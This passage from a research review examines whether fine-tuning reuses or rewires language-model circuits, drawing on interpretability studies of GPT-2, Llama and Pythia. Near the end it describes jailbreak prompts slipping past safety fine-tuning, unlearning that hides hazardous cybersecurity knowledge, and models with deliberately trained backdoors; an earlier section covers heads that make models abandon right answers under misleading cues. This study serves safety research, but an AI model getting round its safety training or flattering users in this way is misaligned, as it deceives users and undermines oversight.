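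Finding that the same blocks matter before and after fine-tuning is a common argument for reuse, but it doesn't establish that the old mechanism survived, because almost every task may need those blocks. This problem doesn't arise in a testbed with one task. A fair baseline is the overlap between circuits for two unrelated tasks in a model that has not been fine-tuned.

Individual neurons were much more specific. Switching off a task's own neurons cost 29.4 points more than switching off another task's. But the neurons changed from one example to the next. Only 3.9% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples of the same task, compared with 88.6% of the heads and blocks. (These figures come from one of the study's two discovery methods, though the other gave a similar contrast.)

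In the compiled model, the unit that computes `is_x` does so on every input and has no other function, so a forecast that it will stay in use has a clear meaning. In a language model, few of the parts used for a task are both specific to that task and the same across examples. Researchers may therefore have trouble stating the corresponding forecast, let alone measuring what it depends on.

### Backup heads

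Some attention heads in GPT-2 small do little until researchers switch off other heads, and then perform those heads' function. The later *InterpBench* models were trained with a penalty against such backup behaviour. The penalty makes it clearer which components form the known circuit, but it also removes a mechanism that fine-tuning can use.

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the name-completion task described earlier. In the original circuit, *name mover* heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and several backup heads can replace them. After three passes through the training data, one backup head was working as a name mover, and its direct contribution to the right name's score had risen from 0.4 to 1.8.

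A researcher comparing lists of important heads would count this head as new. But calling it a replacement would be misleading, because it had already learned to copy names in pretraining and it does the same job as the heads it joined. A forecaster who knew only the main circuit would not have predicted this change. Builders of testbeds could include this case by deliberately giving a model a backup and recording it in the answer key.

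### Normalisation and variety of data

Because compiled and SIIT models usually lack normalisation layers, tests on them may miss the kind of recovery that Palit and colleagues observed. These models' narrow training data may matter more. Pretraining on one task helps a model learn another only if the two are closely related, but a language model has learned from many kinds of text and may already have part of a mechanism for almost any task. Fine-tuning a language model on one subject can also improve its performance on another. Training Llama-7B on arithmetic made it better at keeping track of objects in boxes. The planted circuits described earlier are in broadly trained models, but nobody has reported what fine-tuning does to those circuits.

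### Are single neurons understandable?

Tracr gives every variable in a compiled model its own dimensions. If language models instead pack unrelated features into the same neurons (one form of superposition), fine-tuning one feature should disturb others in ways that a compiled model can't reproduce. In late 2026, several researchers who had taken such packing for granted argued that it is much rarer than the field believed.

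In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata re-examines InceptionV1, the image classifier that had supplied the best-known evidence for superposition, including a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in its late layers to architectural problems and weak tools. When the model was given later architectural improvements but kept the same size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

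Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron *poles* (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

Two other papers provide similar evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to untangle activations. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them, and found that a neuron added two unrelated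 concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, notes that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, also cited there, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, since researchers can know what most of the parts do without knowing how they work together.

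The number of parts in use is also large. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse units of computation. It tests a Qwen model that sends each token through a few of its many MLPs. Keeping only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in those MLPs raised the loss by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applies the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

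For fine-tuning, it matters less whether a neuron does two things at once than whether it serves two purposes at different times. A neuron adds its activation $a(x)$ on input $x$, multiplied by a fixed vector $w$, to the residual stream. If training on one kind of input changes that vector by $\Delta w$, the neuron's contribution on any other input $x'$ changes by

$$a(x')\,\Delta w.$$

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token *John* both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. If a developer trains the model not to name the tool, and training shrinks $w$, the neuron will also contribute less when someone asks who wrote the Gospel. The neuron counts as clean because it adds only one concept, but the effect of fine-tuning still spreads through it from one subject to another.

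The new evidence weakens one objection to compiled testbeds. If most neurons have a describable function, researchers could state forecasts about them, roughly as they can about the named variables in a Tracr model. But Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A forecast about a language model would have to cover many such neurons acting together, and the small programs compiled so far hardly test that.

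### Where language models reused a circuit

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* contains the most detailed account of reuse in a language model. In its task, the model reads a list of what seven boxes contain, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...", and then completes "Box F contains the". Llama-7B answers 66% correctly, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven objects. The researchers compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations with users. Goat and FLoat were fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat with LoRA and FLoat by adjusting all the weights.

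They searched Llama-7B for the attention heads that perform the task and selected 72. They then tested the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model, replacing every other head's output with its average and leaving all the MLP layers intact.

| Model | Whole model | Original 72 heads | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
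| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of 72 heads scored between 0% and 1%. In the two arithmetic models, the old heads alone outperformed the entire original model, so the old circuit had grown stronger. But arithmetic training raised the whole model's accuracy by 16 points, and the old heads alone gained only six or seven. The remaining nine or ten points depend on other heads.

A new search of the arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads that contained roughly all of the original ones. Some of that growth could come from the search method, because it has no clear cut-off for how many heads to include.

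The researchers also tested what the heads do by swapping activations between texts, the kind of swap that is exact in a compiled model. One group of heads seems to carry the *position* of the right object. If so, inserting that group's activations from a text where the question is about the third box should make the model name the third object in the present text, whatever that object is. This happened in Llama-7B, and the same heads had the same role in all three fine-tuned models. This test is better evidence of reuse than a list of important heads, because it would have detected heads that stayed important but changed function.

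A further test copied the outputs of certain heads from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B as it read the same text. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the answer raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. The researchers conclude that these heads carry a better representation of the object after fine-tuning. However, the heads come last in the circuit, so their outputs also reflect what earlier parts of the fine-tuned model contributed. The test therefore shows that the improvement reaches the answer through these heads, but it doesn't show which parts of the model training changed to produce it.

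Chhabra and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still used its original circuit even after very long fine-tuning. The right name's score exceeded the wrong name's by about 3.5 in the original model, 11.56 after three passes through the data and 26.83 after 100. Heads outside the original circuit accounted for 2.2 of this margin after three passes but only 0.41 after 100, so nearly all of the final margin came from the original circuit.

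They then trained copies of the same model on sentences that ended with a random third name. The name movers lost the ability to copy, and the heads that used to suppress only the repeated name now suppressed both names. This overwriting happened almost entirely within the old circuit. A few passes through correct sentences restored the original mechanism. Since the starting model was the same, the data alone determined whether training strengthened the circuit or overwrote it. The synthetic counters were similarly sensitive to their fine-tuning data.

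Gupta and colleagues studied a behaviour that developers never meant to teach. They gave models multiple-choice questions with four kinds of misleading cue:

- the user suggests a wrong answer
- the prompt attributes a wrong earlier answer to the model
- the prompt includes an irrelevant fact about a wrong option
- a worked example shows the same question with the wrong answer

The same few heads were responsible for all four. In two models, heads chosen without looking at one kind of cue still reversed 60% to 98% of the wrong answers that cue caused.

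The researchers then fine-tuned the base model of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue. In chat format, the fine-tuned model followed misleading cues at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight attention heads, found earlier in a separate chat model, undid 54% to 73% of these errors, while resetting random heads undid at most 3%.

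A researcher who compared the models only in chat format might have concluded that fine-tuning had created the tendency to abandon right answers, because base models seldom answer correctly in that format and so have few to abandon. On plain text, which both the base and fine-tuned versions can read, the apparent increase disappeared or reversed in three of four models. Similarly, one of Jain and colleagues' fine-tuned counting models failed with one request token but still counted perfectly with another. Forecasters should therefore test for an existing ability in more than one format before predicting that training will have to build it.

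The final reinforcement learning stage strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. In the test described earlier, swapping attention patterns between the versions before and after that stage moved each version 61% to 73% of the way to the other's behaviour on suggested answers. These results fit amplified reuse, but Gupta and colleagues claim only that later training did not build the circuit they identified, and they found that the circuit plays a modest role outside multiple-choice questions.

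### Where the connections changed

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* chose tasks that its models did badly at first. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematics problem, such as adding numbers, continuing a sequence and finding the least common multiple. At each checkpoint, they estimated a circuit from the top 5% of connections. They then counted how many components entered or left the circuit between consecutive checkpoints, averaged these counts and divided by the number of components in the initial circuit. They did the same for connections. In the three tasks shown in the main text, connections changed two to three times as fast as components. The changes became smaller as training went on.

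Some of that contrast comes from how the researchers counted changes. A component belongs to the circuit as long as any one of its connections does. If a head has ten connections in the circuit and training replaces nine of them, that counts as 18 connection changes (nine removals and nine additions) and no component changes. The researchers also counted changes at every step, so a connection near the 5% threshold that drops out and comes back counts twice, even though the final circuit is the same as the first.

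The circuit found before fine-tuning reproduced the original model's outputs well, scoring 77.5% on addition and subtraction and over 80% on the other tasks. But the original model usually got the problems wrong, so the researchers were comparing a circuit that produces wrong answers with one that produces right answers. A large difference between the two doesn't mean that training discarded a working method.

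### How both findings could be right

According to the paper that reported changing connections, earlier studies got different results because they used tasks the models could already do or fine-tuned the models on general data. GPT-2 gets about 98% of indirect object questions right before any fine-tuning, so building another mechanism during training would improve its accuracy very little.

| Study | Ability before fine-tuning | What the researchers compared | Finding |
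|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, Llama-7B | 66% correct | Heads and what they carry | Old circuit stronger, with heads added |
| Names, GPT-2 small | About 98% correct | Heads and what they do | Old circuit stronger, a backup recruited |
| Misleading cues, several models | Already present in plain text | Effect of resetting heads | Old heads still responsible |
| Mathematics, Pythia-1.4B | Mostly wrong | Top 5% of connections | Many connections replaced |

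This matches Jain and colleagues' synthetic results, in which models mostly kept their mechanisms when they could already do the new task and the data ruled out a shortcut.

But the four studies also differ in what they measured, and the one that found the most change is the only one that counted connections. The method used to find a circuit can also greatly affect the result. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* ran two discovery methods on the same tasks and models, and compared the circuits with the overlap score that Seth and colleagues used, which is 1 for identical circuits. The two methods' circuits for the same task scored 0.23 on average. Circuits for two *different* tasks scored 0.56 when both were found with the method used in the mathematics study. The boxes study used a different technique, so the two groups might have described their models quite differently if they had exchanged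 methods.

The findings are also compatible at the level of connections. Arithmetic training expanded the box-tracking circuit from 72 heads to 175, and each added head brings new connections. Counting connections would probably have shown a large change, even though the model still solved the task by tracking position.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by applying both measurements to the same models, some initially good at the new task and some bad. A compiled model would be particularly useful because, if swapping `is_x` shows that the fine-tuned model still uses the variable, researchers can count how many connections changed anyway, and so learn how much turnover to expect when the mechanism stays the same.

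### From formal languages to English, and from a grammar to Llama

Two studies have tested whether a mechanism or a finding from synthetic data carries over to natural language. In one, *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on formal languages and then on English. Formal languages with nested structure helped the models most in learning English. After this initial training, a model with a billion weights reached the same loss with 33% fewer training tokens. Attention heads it acquired on the formal language also remained crucial to its performance on tests of English syntax.

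This is a demanding test of whether mechanisms survive further training, because learning English from scratch requires far more change than a typical fine-tuning run. It also supports the idea that mechanisms learned on artificial data can be useful for real text, which Jain and colleagues' TinyStories experiments could not show. It does not show whether the heads still ran the same algorithm. Training could have changed what they compute while keeping them important, as happened to the name movers in GPT-2 small. Researchers could check by identifying a variable that the heads carry in the formal language, such as nesting depth, and swapping its value in the model trained on English.

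Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) started from a real problem, safety fine-tuning, and built a synthetic version of it in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*. Each artificial prompt combines a task, such as "design", with an object, such as a bicycle or a bomb, and whether the request is unsafe depends on the combination. They fine-tuned small models on this data with three common safety methods.

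All three made small changes to the MLP weights, which moved unsafe inputs towards the weights' *null space*. The null space of a matrix $W$ is the set of vectors $x$ for which $Wx = 0$, so a layer passes on little or nothing of an input in it. Safe and unsafe inputs then formed separate clusters. Jailbreak prompts produced activations closer to the safe cluster, and the models treated them as safe. This resembles a wrapper, since a small change blocks certain inputs while the underlying abilities survive.

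Jain, Lubana and colleagues then looked for the same patterns in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, and found supporting evidence where they could run comparable tests. This result is closer to a transferred prediction than anything in the separate studies of reuse and rewiring, because the researchers used the synthetic model to decide what to look for in the real ones. But they could not control what the Llama models had learned in pretraining, and the shared pattern describes how the models respond to unsafe inputs, not the whole mechanism that produces an answer.

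More recent evidence from language models also suggests that such training tends to hide abilities. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. Some of these models contained backdoors or other behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into them. Researchers can check whether a method finds these known behaviours, but they still do not know the true mechanisms behind them.
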